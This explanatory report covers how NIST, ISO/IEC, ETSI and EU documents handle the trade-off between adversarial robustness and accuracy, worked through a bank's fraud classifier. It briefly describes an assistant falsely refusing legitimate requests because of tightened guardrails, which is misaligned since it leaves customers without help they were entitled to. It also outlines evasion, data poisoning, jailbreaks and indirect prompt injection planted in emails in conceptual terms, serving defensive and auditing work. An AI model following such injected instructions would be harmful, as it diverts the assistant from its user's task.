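# Adversarial robustness and performance in AI standards: how the trade-off is measured, decided and monitored

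## Accuracy, robustness and security, and the kinds of document that govern them

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working as intended when someone deliberately crafts inputs to make it fail. Protecting a system against such inputs often makes it perform worse in other ways. It may make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, respond more slowly or refuse requests it should have met. Governments and standards bodies ask organisations, through published frameworks, standards and codes, to weigh these drawbacks against the added protection.

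Criminals have good reason to attack such a detector. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, puts worldwide losses from card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024. The bank's staff cannot read every payment, so a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) scores each one and blocks those that look fraudulent. Criminals probe the classifier by sending a payment, seeing whether it goes through, changing a detail and trying again. The bank responds with adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs, here doctored payments, so that it learns to resist them. If this works but the hardened model also blocks more honest customers, the bank must decide whether to put it into service.

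### Accuracy when fraud is rare

Accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that a system handles correctly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define accuracy more generally in their joint vocabulary, *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022), as how close results are to the true values or to values accepted as true. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this definition for its AI Risk Management Framework and sets out the framework's terms in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

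Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of fraud detection. In one dataset that Zeng and colleagues use, only 0.17% of the 284,807 card transactions are fraudulent, so a model that let every payment through would be right 99.83% of the time without catching any fraud.

In an invented example, 1,700 of a million payments are fraudulent, the same rate as in that dataset. The bank's original model catches 80% of the frauds when nobody disguises them and blocks 0.5% of honest payments, about 5,000, so its accuracy is 99.47%. After hardening, it still catches 80% but blocks 1% of honest payments, about 10,000, and its accuracy drops to 98.97%. Both models score below the useless model. The drop of half a percentage point represents about 5,000 more honest payments blocked.

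If the criminals disguise all 1,700 frauds, and the original model catches 30% of them and the hardened one 65%, the attack success rate (the share of attacks in which the attacker reaches a stated goal) falls from 70% to 35%. With the hardened model, the bank stops about 600 more frauds and blocks about 5,000 more honest payments, roughly eight for each extra fraud stopped. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still handles correctly under a stated attack. If the bank computes it over all payments, it falls from 99.38% to 98.94%, which obscures the hardened model's better performance against the attack it was built to withstand. It falls because the extra honest payments blocked outnumber the extra frauds caught.

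So the bank has to count its two kinds of error separately. NIST asks that measures of accuracy account for false positives (honest payments blocked) and false negatives (frauds let through). Zeng and colleagues rank models by a score that combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its alarms that are real frauds. Neither approach determines how many honest payments the bank should be willing to block to stop one fraud.

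### Why robustness and resistance to an attacker differ

ISO/IEC and NIST both define robustness in the general sense as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". For the bank, those circumstances include the December rush, a new model of phone and customers who travel. ISO and IEC took the definition from an earlier AI vocabulary but changed "any" circumstances to "a variety of". The earlier wording would have required a robust system to hold up against attackers too, whereas now whoever runs the test chooses the circumstances and can leave attackers out.

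General robustness doesn't guarantee adversarial robustness, because an attacker searches for inputs that fool the model. Suppose that one disguise in a thousand gets a fraudulent payment past a bank's model. Ordinary variation will produce such a disguise about one time in a thousand, and the bank can fairly call the model robust. A criminal who tries disguises at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works within a thousand attempts, and can then reuse it until the bank notices. Attackers can also do better than guessing at random. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences, reports that recent methods that rely only on submitting inputs and observing the outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Adversarial robustness doesn't guarantee general robustness either, since a model hardened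 against doctored payments may still make errors when honest customers change their habits.

An attacker also chooses what is worth attacking. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, describe a criminal who starts with a $200 payment from an Android phone and changes the amount and the device until the detector lets it through. Research on images usually requires the attacker's changes to be so small that nobody would notice them. That makes little sense for payments, where a jump from $200 to $2,000 suits the criminal very well. Kireev and colleagues therefore measure an attack by its utility, the gain from the altered payment minus the cost of altering it:

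u(x\*) = g(x\*) − c(x, x\*)

Here x is the original payment, x\* the altered one, g the gain and c the cost. The criminal goes ahead only if u reaches some minimum. If a disguise costs $300, a $200 fraud loses $100, while a $2,000 fraud makes $1,700. In the experiments, defences that treated every attack as equally important could leave a model weaker against attackers who target larger sums.

A claim of adversarial robustness therefore means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Zeng and colleagues point out that a criminal may influence the details of a transaction or self-reported information, but cannot freely rewrite credit-bureau records, internal risk scores or an account's history. How a tester handles these limits can decide the result. The researchers first attacked a model on a set of loan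 records without applying the rules for valid records, then discarded the invalid ones, which left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. When they built the rules and the attacker's limits into the attack itself, with the same budget for changes, they got 2,832.3, so a lender who had run only the first test would have wrongly thought the model nearly safe.

### Security, resilience and usability

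ISO/IEC define security as resistance to "intentional, unauthorized act(s)" meant to harm or damage a system. Their definitions of accuracy, robustness, resilience and usability do not refer to a deliberate attacker. NIST did not adopt the ISO/IEC definition of security. Under its framework, a system is secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use.

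The bank's fraudsters do not fit neatly under either text. They use the payment channel as any customer does, without breaking into any system, and the classifier keeps running undamaged while they steal money. Vassilev and colleagues' term "integrity violation" fits better. It describes an attack that forces a system to perform against its intended objectives.

ISO/IEC defines resilience as a system's ability to maintain its functions and structure through internal and external change, and to "degrade gracefully" when necessary. NIST adapts this wording and adds the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. For example, a resilient bank might send more payments to human reviewers while it repairs a classifier that criminals have learned to evade.

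Usability is the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals, in a particular setting, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Blocking a customer's honest payment at the till reduces usability. NIST does not include usability among the seven trustworthiness characteristics it asks organisations to balance, so in its scheme the blocked payment counts mainly as a false positive, under accuracy.

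NIST publications also use "robustness" in two senses. NIST groups robustness with accuracy under "valid and reliable", but puts adversarial examples under "secure and resilient". Read strictly, its remark that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension" is therefore about robustness in the general sense. Vassilev and colleagues, in a report for the same agency, use "robustness" to mean withstanding attacks, and they see an inherent trade-off between this property and accuracy. An auditor who finds "we tested robustness" in the bank's files should ask which of the two the bank tested. The wording may also change, since NIST is revising its framework and the ISO/IEC vocabulary is under review.

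### Attacks, by what they achieve

A doctored payment is an adversarial example, an altered input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Such attacks happen outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, from people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made fairly simple alterations and used none of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

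Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker controls part of the training data and so shapes the resulting model. If criminals can influence the records on which the bank retrains its classifier, the next version may be less accurate overall. Or it may be wrong only about a few payments that the criminals care about, or only when a payment carries a particular mark. Anyone who relies on accuracy figures can miss these narrower failures. Ordinary test payments do not carry the mark, for example, so the figure barely changes.

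Jailbreaks and prompt injection concern language models. The bank's fraud classifier is not a language model, but the bank may well also use one as an assistant that answers customers and reads their emails. The assistant has guardrails, which are rules, filters or trained behaviours meant to block unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to do what its guardrails forbid. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone plants an instruction in material that the model reads, such as an email about a disputed charge, and diverts the model from the user's task. (Vassilev and colleagues also count instructions that the user types as prompt injection, and call the planted kind "indirect".) Tighter guardrails lead to false refusals, in which a model or filter blocks a legitimate request. For example, the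 assistant may refuse to tell a customer how a common scam works, much as the fraud classifier may block a legitimate card payment.

The catalogue also covers attacks that slow a system down or make it unavailable to other users, and attacks that extract private data or details of the model. No attack in the catalogue has a defence as well established as good encryption. Cryptographic algorithms often have formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues write that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work. This helps explain why documents on AI security tend to call for a process or a test and seldom set a level of protection.

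### Kinds of document and their force

TS 5723 only defines words, so it places no requirements on the bank. Other documents contain recommendations or requirements. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard for AI, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers assessing the robustness of neural networks. Codes of practice include the British government's code on the cyber security of AI and the EU's code for general-purpose models, both from 2025. Harmonised standards give technical detail to EU law. They are written by CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and by ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.

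| Kind of document | Who writes it | What it contains | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary risk framework | Usually a public agency | Aims and recommended steps for managing risk | Nothing, by itself |
| Certifiable management-system standard | Committees of national standards bodies | Requirements for how an organisation runs its work | No certificate from an outside auditor |
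| Technical test standard | International, European or national standards bodies | Methods for measuring a property | Results that others find hard to compare or accept |
| Code of practice | A government, a regulator, an industry or experts they appoint | Practices expected of a group of organisations | Depends on the law behind it; sometimes a duty to show compliance in another way |
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the European Commission's request | A technical way of meeting an EU law | Loss of a legal presumption of compliance |

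An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that the bank runs an orderly process for its AI, but not that the fraud classifier resists attack. Judging the classifier's resistance requires a test result that specifies the threat model.

In autumn 2026 NIST began replacing the label AI with SI, for "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* page explains that Executive Order 14434 of 29 September directed it to use the term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House's stated reason, that the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". The order gives SI the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems.

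Under either label, NIST calls its guidelines voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues add that their report creates no legal requirement or defence, "nor does it have the force or effect of law". Such a text can still bind a bank or its supplier, because other people can attach consequences to it. The simplest way is through a contract. If the company that sells a bank its classifier promises to follow NIST's framework and then ignores it, the company is in breach. Public bodies do something similar when they make a standard a condition of bidding. Even without a formal reference to a framework, a supervisor's examiner reviewing a bank's model controls can ask the bank to justify leaving out a step that a well-known framework recommends.

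Legislators can also write a voluntary text into a statute. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. Standards bodies know this may happen, and ISO/IEC reminded reviewers of the final draft of TS 5723 that drafts may become standards "to which reference may be made in national regulations".

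The European arrangement is more formal. An EU law lays down what a product must achieve, and a harmonised standard sets out a way to achieve it. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. A company that takes another route has to show that it complies. The presumption matters only where the law applies. The EU's AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of the systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The requirements would therefore cover a bank's model that decides on personal loans but not its fraud classifier, which criminals probe every day.

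## What NIST's frameworks ask and what they leave to the organisation

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) covers both the bank's fraud classifier and its loan model, because NIST wrote it for every sector and every use of AI. It gives the bank a vocabulary, a list of results to aim for and advice on who should take part in decisions. It gives no figure for how many honest payments the bank may block to stop one fraud. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which is the amount of risk an organisation has decided to accept in pursuit of its aims.

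### Four functions and seven characteristics

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the practical part of the framework, has four functions. Under GOVERN, an organisation sets its policies and makes particular people responsible for risk. Under MAP, it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under MEASURE, it tests the system and tracks the results. Under MANAGE, it decides what to do about the risks it has found, including whether to deploy the system. The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of which describe a result, such as documented test sets, without prescribing how to achieve it. A separate online Playbook, which is voluntary like the rest of the framework, suggests ways to achieve these results.

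NIST writes that these actions are not a checklist, that an organisation with a governance structure in place may perform the functions in any order, and that some organisations may apply only some of the categories. A supplier can therefore truthfully tell the bank that it "follows the NIST framework" even if it skipped security testing. The bank learns more by asking which subcategories the supplier applied and reading the record for each.

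NIST names seven trustworthiness characteristics for the organisation to measure and balance. Two are "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". The other five are safety, privacy, fairness (which includes managing harmful bias), accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. How much each matters depends on the context of use, and NIST adds that all seven rarely apply in every setting.

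NIST gives two hints about how to weigh the characteristics of trustworthiness. It calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws them as the base for the others. It also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Neither hint helps the bank much. If validity is a minimum requirement, the bank still has to decide where to set the minimum, and both of its models may well meet it. To find the weakest characteristic, the bank would have to compare a 1% rate of blocked honest payments with a 35% attack success rate on a common scale, which NIST doesn't provide.

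### The passage on trade-offs

NIST treats conflict between the characteristics of a trustworthy system as normal, and warns that addressing each one separately will not ensure that a system is trustworthy. It gives three examples. Interpretability (how well people can make sense of an output in its context) may conflict with privacy. Predictive accuracy may conflict with interpretability. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy, which affects decisions about fairness.

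None of these describes a trade-off between security and accuracy. NIST comes closest when it remarks that "inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced, and transparent systems" are undesirable. The bank can infer that a hardened classifier is undesirable if it makes too many mistakes, but NIST does not say that hardening causes the mistakes. When discussing privacy, NIST mentions trade-offs between security and privacy, but not between security and accuracy.

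NIST's statement that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension with one another" appears under "valid and reliable", so on a strict reading it leaves out attackers and is not the missing example. A more generous reading does cover the bank's problem. NIST wants robust systems to work in uses that nobody initially anticipated, and an attack might count as one. It also writes that resilience "relates to robustness" and extends to adversarial use of a model or its data. Even so, the statement is a single sentence, with no account of what causes the tension, how large it can be or what an organisation should do on finding it.

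Because accuracy and resistance to attack come under separate headings, the conflict between them could go unnoticed inside a bank. Suppose the data scientists take charge of "valid and reliable" and the security team of "secure and resilient". The data scientists report that the hardened model is still accurate, and the security team reports that the attack success rate has halved. Both reports are correct, but nobody has had to compare the 5,000 extra blocked payments with the 600 extra frauds stopped. NIST warns against handling the characteristics separately, but the bank has to recognise for itself that the warning applies here.

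NIST says that analysis can show whether a trade-off exists and how large it is, but does "not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values at stake in the context, and the organisation should reach it transparently and be able to justify it. People should use their judgment to choose the metrics and the exact threshold values. The decision to deploy should rest on the relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits, with input from a broad set of interested parties. For the bank, those parties would include customers who lose money to fraud and customers whose cards it declines, two mostly separate groups.

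So NIST does place conditions on how the bank reaches its answer, and an auditor can check whether the bank wrote down its reasons and whether anyone outside the model team had a say. But the passage gives an auditor no basis for concluding that 10,000 blocked payments in a million are too many.

A bank that buys its classifier may also get a trade-off it would not have chosen. NIST notes that a system's developer and the organisation that deploys it may see the trustworthiness characteristics differently, and that an outside supplier's risk tolerance may not match its customer's. The supplier may have hardened the model to win a security-minded client, leaving the bank to handle calls from customers whose payments are declined. Under MANAGE 1.4, the organisation documents the remaining risks for those who acquire the system and those who use it. If the supplier has done this properly, the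 bank can see how the model balances robustness against performance.

### From risk tolerance to the decision to deploy

Five of the 72 subcategories bear most directly on testing a hardened system and deciding whether to release it.

| Subcategory | What NIST asks for | What the bank has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5 | Determine and document the organisation's risk tolerances | The tolerances, and the units in which to state them |
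| MEASURE 2.5 | Demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable; document the limits on how far its performance carries over to new conditions | The measure of accuracy and the pass mark |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Evaluate safety risks regularly; demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within tolerance and that the system can fail safely | A view on whether fraud counts as a safety risk |
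| MEASURE 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience, as identified under MAP | The attacks to test, the effort to put into them and what counts as good enough |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Determine whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed | The decision and its grounds |

Under MEASURE 2.5 the bank has to demonstrate that the classifier is valid and reliable, but under MEASURE 2.7 it only has to evaluate and document security and resilience. If the bank finds that 70% of disguised frauds get through and records the result, it has done what MEASURE 2.7 describes. This difference means that when a defence reduces accuracy, an organisation in a hurry to release could easily favour accuracy over security.

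MEASURE 2.6, which concerns safety, is stricter because it ties test results to risk tolerance. A bank could reasonably apply it to a card-fraud classifier by treating large-scale theft as a safety risk, since the definition of a safe system that NIST takes from ISO/IEC covers danger to property as well as to life, health and the environment. A bank could also argue that card fraud falls outside MEASURE 2.6, because NIST's discussion of safety draws on transport and healthcare and gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death.

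MEASURE 2.7 also depends on the earlier MAP work, because the bank evaluates security "as identified in the map function". An attack that nobody listed under MAP may therefore never be tested. If the analysts thought of stolen card numbers but not of a criminal who sends a payment, changes a detail and tries again, even a thorough test of the listed attacks will miss the second attack. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation documents the risks or characteristics that it will not or cannot measure, which gives some protection. That list is a reasonable place for an auditor to start when judging what a security evaluation is worth. Under MEASURE 1.3, the organisation also brings in independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

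Honest customers are considered under MAP 3.2, where the organisation examines the financial and other harm that errors may cause and relates it to its risk tolerance. This is the natural place for the bank to estimate the staff time, fees and customers it loses when it declines a card. It could then compare eight blocked payments with one fraud stopped, though NIST does not ask it to.

Two banks with the same two models and the same test results can follow the same NIST subcategories and deploy different models. Bank A has decided to block no more than 0.6% of honest payments, so it keeps the original model, which blocks 0.5%, and records that 70% of disguised frauds succeed. Bank B has decided that no more than 40% of disguised frauds may succeed, so it switches to the hardened model, which lets 35% succeed and blocks 1% of honest payments. Both banks can show an auditor a documented tolerance,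 test results for accuracy and security, and a decision to deploy.

Bank C has adopted both limits, and neither model meets them. For such cases NIST describes measurement as "a traceable basis" for management decisions and lists options that include recalibrating the system, reducing the impact of its errors, adding other controls and withdrawing it. Bank C might raise the score at which the hardened model blocks a payment, which would block fewer honest customers but let some more fraud through. It might ask customers to confirm suspicious payments by phone instead of declining them, or send these payments to human reviewers. Under MANAGE 2.1, it should also consider workable alternatives that do not use AI. This advice is useful, and it shows that an organisation often has more options than choosing between two models. If every option fails one of the two limits, however, Bank C has to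 relax a limit or give up the system, and the framework does not favour either limit.

The difference between A and B may be reasonable, for example because A's customers mostly make small purchases and B's move large sums, or it may be a matter of convenience. NIST expects most users to go through MAP before MEASURE, but it allows any order, and no subcategory requires the bank to set its tolerance before the test results come in. A bank could run the tests, pick the model it likes and then write a tolerance that this model meets. Some revision is legitimate, since NIST expects tolerances to change as systems, policies and norms evolve. An auditor should compare the date on the tolerance with the date on the results, and ask for the reasons if the tolerance came second.

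NIST sets one limit. If a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, the organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk. This would apply to a classifier that criminals were exploiting to empty thousands of accounts. It doesn't help an organisation choose between two tolerable models when each is worse than the other in one respect, which is the ordinary case.

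### Adversarial testing in the Generative AI Profile

The framework dates from January 2023, and its text on security offers little help to someone testing the bank's customer assistant. NIST (2024) partly addressed this with the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which it approved in July 2024. A profile applies the framework's four functions to a particular setting or technology. This one covers generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in all sectors.

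According to the AI Alliance, an industry and research consortium, the NIST document lists 12 risks, including information security, and suggests actions grouped by function. Each action has an identifier, a description and a list of the risks it addresses.

For MEASURE 2.7, NIST suggests red teaming, a structured exercise in which people or programs try to make a system fail so that its owners can fix the failures. The exercise should test how well the system withstands prompt injection, adversarial examples, data poisoning and attempts to extract the model, and whether people can abuse it to attack other systems. NIST separately suggests verifying that fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, has not weakened the safety and security controls. This matters for a bank that fine-tunes a general model on its customer correspondence, because the supplier tested the model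 before that training.

This improves on "evaluated and documented" because it gives the tester named attacks to try. But neither action specifies a number of attempts or an attack success rate at which the assistant fails, so a team can report that it did the red teaming whether it tried ten prompts or ten thousand.

The layout also lists the risks that each action addresses, but not what the action may make worse. False refusals have no heading of their own among the 12 risks, which range from information on chemical and biological weapons to intellectual property. A bank that works through the catalogue will therefore see red teaming as a gain for information security. If it responds to the findings with tighter guardrails, and the assistant stops explaining common scams to worried customers, the bank will find out only if someone is counting refusals.

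### Whether NIST should supply a method

NIST can be criticised for naming the problem and leaving the organisation to solve it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US controls on the most capable models, makes a similar objection, that companies now decide for themselves "how much protection is enough". It compares AI with nuclear facilities, which the authorities sort into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards. AI has no such scale, so developers write their own. The proposal would have NIST write a common set of hazard levels within six months, together with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, and would place independent examiners inside the companies.

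The proposal concerns weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so its hazard levels would not help with a fraud classifier. But the objection still applies. If the organisation that profits from a system also sets the standard for its safety, compliance with the framework shows that it made a decision but is little evidence of whether the decision was good, as with Banks A and B.

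NIST acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and that people can oversimplify or game the existing measures. It expects businesses, governments and academics to go on debating how to weigh harms against costs and benefits. It also concedes that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where the difficulties of specifying a risk tolerance remain unresolved. This matters because much of NIST's framework depends on the tolerance that the organisation sets under MAP 1.5. Attackers make that tolerance harder to set, because NIST defines risk by the size and likelihood of a harm, and the likelihood of a fraud can rise suddenly once criminals find a disguise that works.

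A framework meant for every sector could not set suitable numerical limits. NIST's stated aims include applying to any AI technology and offering a catalogue of outcomes and approaches instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements". A rule that no system may block more than 1% of legitimate inputs would be too lax for card payments, since it would allow 10,000 declined customers in every million. The same rule might be needlessly strict for a filter that holds suspicious email attachments until a technician has looked at them, because a wrongly held attachment arrives an hour late and little harm is done. A company could also meet a fixed limit on the attack success rate by testing with weak attacks, because the rate depends on how hard the tester tries.

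NIST tells organisations to follow the criteria and tolerances that their sector, discipline or profession has already established, and to define a reasonable tolerance of their own only where no such guidelines exist. Some of this guidance is appearing in banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). The framework includes testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge, and it sorts systems into illustrative tiers of risk. A supervisor who sees many banks is much better placed than NIST to judge whether a given rate of declined payments is unusual.

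The reply works for thresholds but much less well for method. A hospital and a bank need different limits, but they could reach them by the same steps: test accuracy and resistance to attack on the same version of the system, estimate the cost of each kind of error, fix the tolerances before seeing the results, and record the options they turned down. NIST could ask for all of this without knowing anything about either sector. Its framework already includes most of the material, with costs under MAP 3.2, tolerances under MAP 1.5 and test results under MEASURE 2.5 and 2.7, but it has no subcategory in which the organisation has to bring them together. NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks partly fills this gap with a comparison based on the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another.

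Each added step may make firms less likely to use a voluntary framework, particularly small firms, which NIST acknowledges may face different challenges from large ones. But a firm could skip this subcategory, as it can any other, and its auditor would at least see that it had.

### The drafts of 2025 and 2026

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0, for public comment. The diagram accompanying the announcement shows the same four functions as version 1.0. Under a rule NIST set in 2023, the first digit of the version number changes only with a major revision, so the agency considers the new text a major revision.

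Some of the pressure for a revision was political. On its web page for *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), NIST explains that the White House told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction covers the category GOVERN 3, which is about diversity and inclusion in the workforce, but not the passages on accuracy, robustness and security. Version 1.0 remains the finished version for now. A bank that writes "the NIST framework" into a supplier's contract should add the version number, or the two sides may later find they meant different texts.

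A month earlier, on 9 November, NIST had published a draft new edition of its catalogue of attacks and defences, numbered SP 2400-102. Vassilev and colleagues again provide a taxonomy, a glossary and ways to mitigate attacks and manage their consequences. Comments are due by 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, as well as producing text. A new index lists these attacks so that other documents can refer to them precisely. If the bank's assistant began to issue refunds, its testers could use the index to name the attacks they had tried in terms that an outside auditor would recognise. The draft's stated purpose is to give later standards and practice guides a common language.

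NIST is also extending its general cybersecurity guidance to AI. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, built on the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk in organisations of every kind. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft adds three focus areas, called Secure, Detect and Thwart, to the outcomes of the existing framework. It covers both the cybersecurity risks of AI systems and the use of AI to strengthen an organisation's defences. NIST planned to use the comments it received to prepare an initial public draft. It also scheduled a workshop for 14 January 2026, which, according to the NIST notice, would include a related project on security controls.

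That project, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, starts from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *AI Research* page lists five proposed cases: adapting and using generative AI as an assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, using a single AI agent, using several agents together, and security controls for AI developers. The bank's fraud classifier would come under predictive AI and its customer assistant under generative AI, so the bank may need two overlays.

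The overlays should tell a security team what to put in place in much more detail than MEASURE 2.7 does. Their stated aim is to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, not accuracy, so a bank that installs every control in the overlay for predictive AI will still need the tests under MEASURE 2.5 to learn how many honest customers the controls turn away. The controls also may not stop every attack. In August 2026 the NIST page still carried a warning, close in wording to one in the 2023 framework, that existing guidance cannot comprehensively address evasion attacks, in which a criminal disguises a payment to get it past the classifier.

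## What ISO, ETSI and European documents ask

None of the finished ISO, ETSI or EU documents on AI sets a limit on how often a fraud classifier may fail under attack or how many honest payments it may block. They differ in how firmly they require an organisation to set its own limits, and in what it must record. The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring the provider of a high-risk system to fix its thresholds before testing and to record the trade-offs it made. From December 2027 these duties will apply to the bank's loan model but not to its fraud classifier, for which the bank has only voluntary standards.

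The ETSI standard, the British code and EU legislation are free to download. ISO and IEC sell their standards, and the free previews generally stop after the definitions. A customer who wants to know what a supplier's ISO certificate covers has to buy the standard or rely on the supplier's description.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) specifies requirements for an AI management system, the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organisation runs its AI. The bank first writes criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then assesses its systems, chooses controls for the risks it finds, and checks them against the 38 controls in Annex A for omissions. Next it writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies including or leaving out each one. Management approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

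Annex A has no control specifically for adversarial testing. The nearest control requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system, and by what criteria. A bank could satisfy it by testing the classifier on last year's payments, without any adversarial inputs, if its risk assessment had not listed evasion. If the assessment does list evasion, a competent auditor will look for a control that addresses it and for records showing that the control works. An annex of objectives that an organisation may want to pursue includes both robustness and security, but ISO and IEC provide no rule for cases where pursuing one objective sets back another.

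In effect, the auditor checks whether the bank follows its own rules. Suppose the bank's criteria allow at most 40% of disguised frauds to succeed, but 70% succeed in a test. If the bank has neither treated the risk nor formally accepted it, the auditor should record a nonconformity. If the criteria had allowed 75%, the same classifier would have passed with the same test result. A certificate's scope may also be limited to one of a supplier's departments or products. A buyer learns more from the scope and the statement of applicability than from the certificate itself.

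ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is guidance on AI risk management and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify against it. It adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on managing risk, which is closer to the bank's problem than 42001 is. Under ISO 31000, choosing a remedy means balancing its benefits against costs, effort and disadvantages, and the standard warns that a remedy can bring new risks. The hardened classifier does this, since it reduces fraud but declines more honest payments. A bank that follows the guidance will enter the declined payments in the same risk register as the fraud, where somebody has to look at both. The bank still has to decide how many declined payments it will accept to stop one fraud.

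### ISO/IEC 24029, 25059 and 27090

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks is the closest that ISO and IEC have to a standard for testing whether a model itself resists attack. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, empirical and formal methods and describes a workflow in which testers state their robustness goals, run the tests and judge whether the results meet them. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of trial attacks. CEN-CENELEC's entry for a European version with identical text, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, gives its scope as how to "select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties".

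The organisation chooses which property to prove. The bank might try to prove that whenever the model flags a payment, it still flags the payment after the sender changes the device and the time of day. A successful proof would cover only those changes, so it would not apply if a criminal also changed the amount. The proof would also not show how often the model wrongly flags honest customers' payments. A model that flagged every payment would have the property, but it would flag every honest payment too. Anyone who receives a robustness proof should therefore ask for the accuracy of the same version of the model. The series is also of limited use to a bank whose classifier is not a neural network, and many fraud detectors use decision trees.

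ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, is a quality model, which is a structured list of the properties that make an AI system good. It extends the ISO/IEC model for ordinary software. Robustness comes under reliability, correctness of results comes under functional suitability, and security has its own heading. A bank writing a tender can use the list to ask bidders for a measurement under each heading, but the standard sets no passing thresholds. Because correctness and resistance to attack appear under different headings, the standard also encourages the same division of labour as NIST's framework.

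ISO/IEC 27090 will offer guidance on security threats to AI systems. In May 2026, the European committees cited it as the source of the data poisoning definition in their own draft cybersecurity standard. ISO/IEC 27090 was still a draft international standard then, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. A supplier who advertises "compliance with ISO/IEC 27090" based on that draft is promising to follow guidance that may still change.

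### ETSI's baseline and the British code

ETSI's standard began as a UK government plan to write a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and then turn it into a global standard through ETSI. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025 and raised it to a full European Standard that December as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

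The British and ETSI texts share thirteen principles and have nearly identical provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so it binds only those who have chosen to follow the code. Here are the provisions that matter most to someone testing a fraud classifier:

| ETSI provision | Force within the standard | Content |
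|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-1 | Required | Before creating a system, document the business need, the AI security risks and the plans for reducing them |
| 5.1.2-2 | Required | Design and build the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures |
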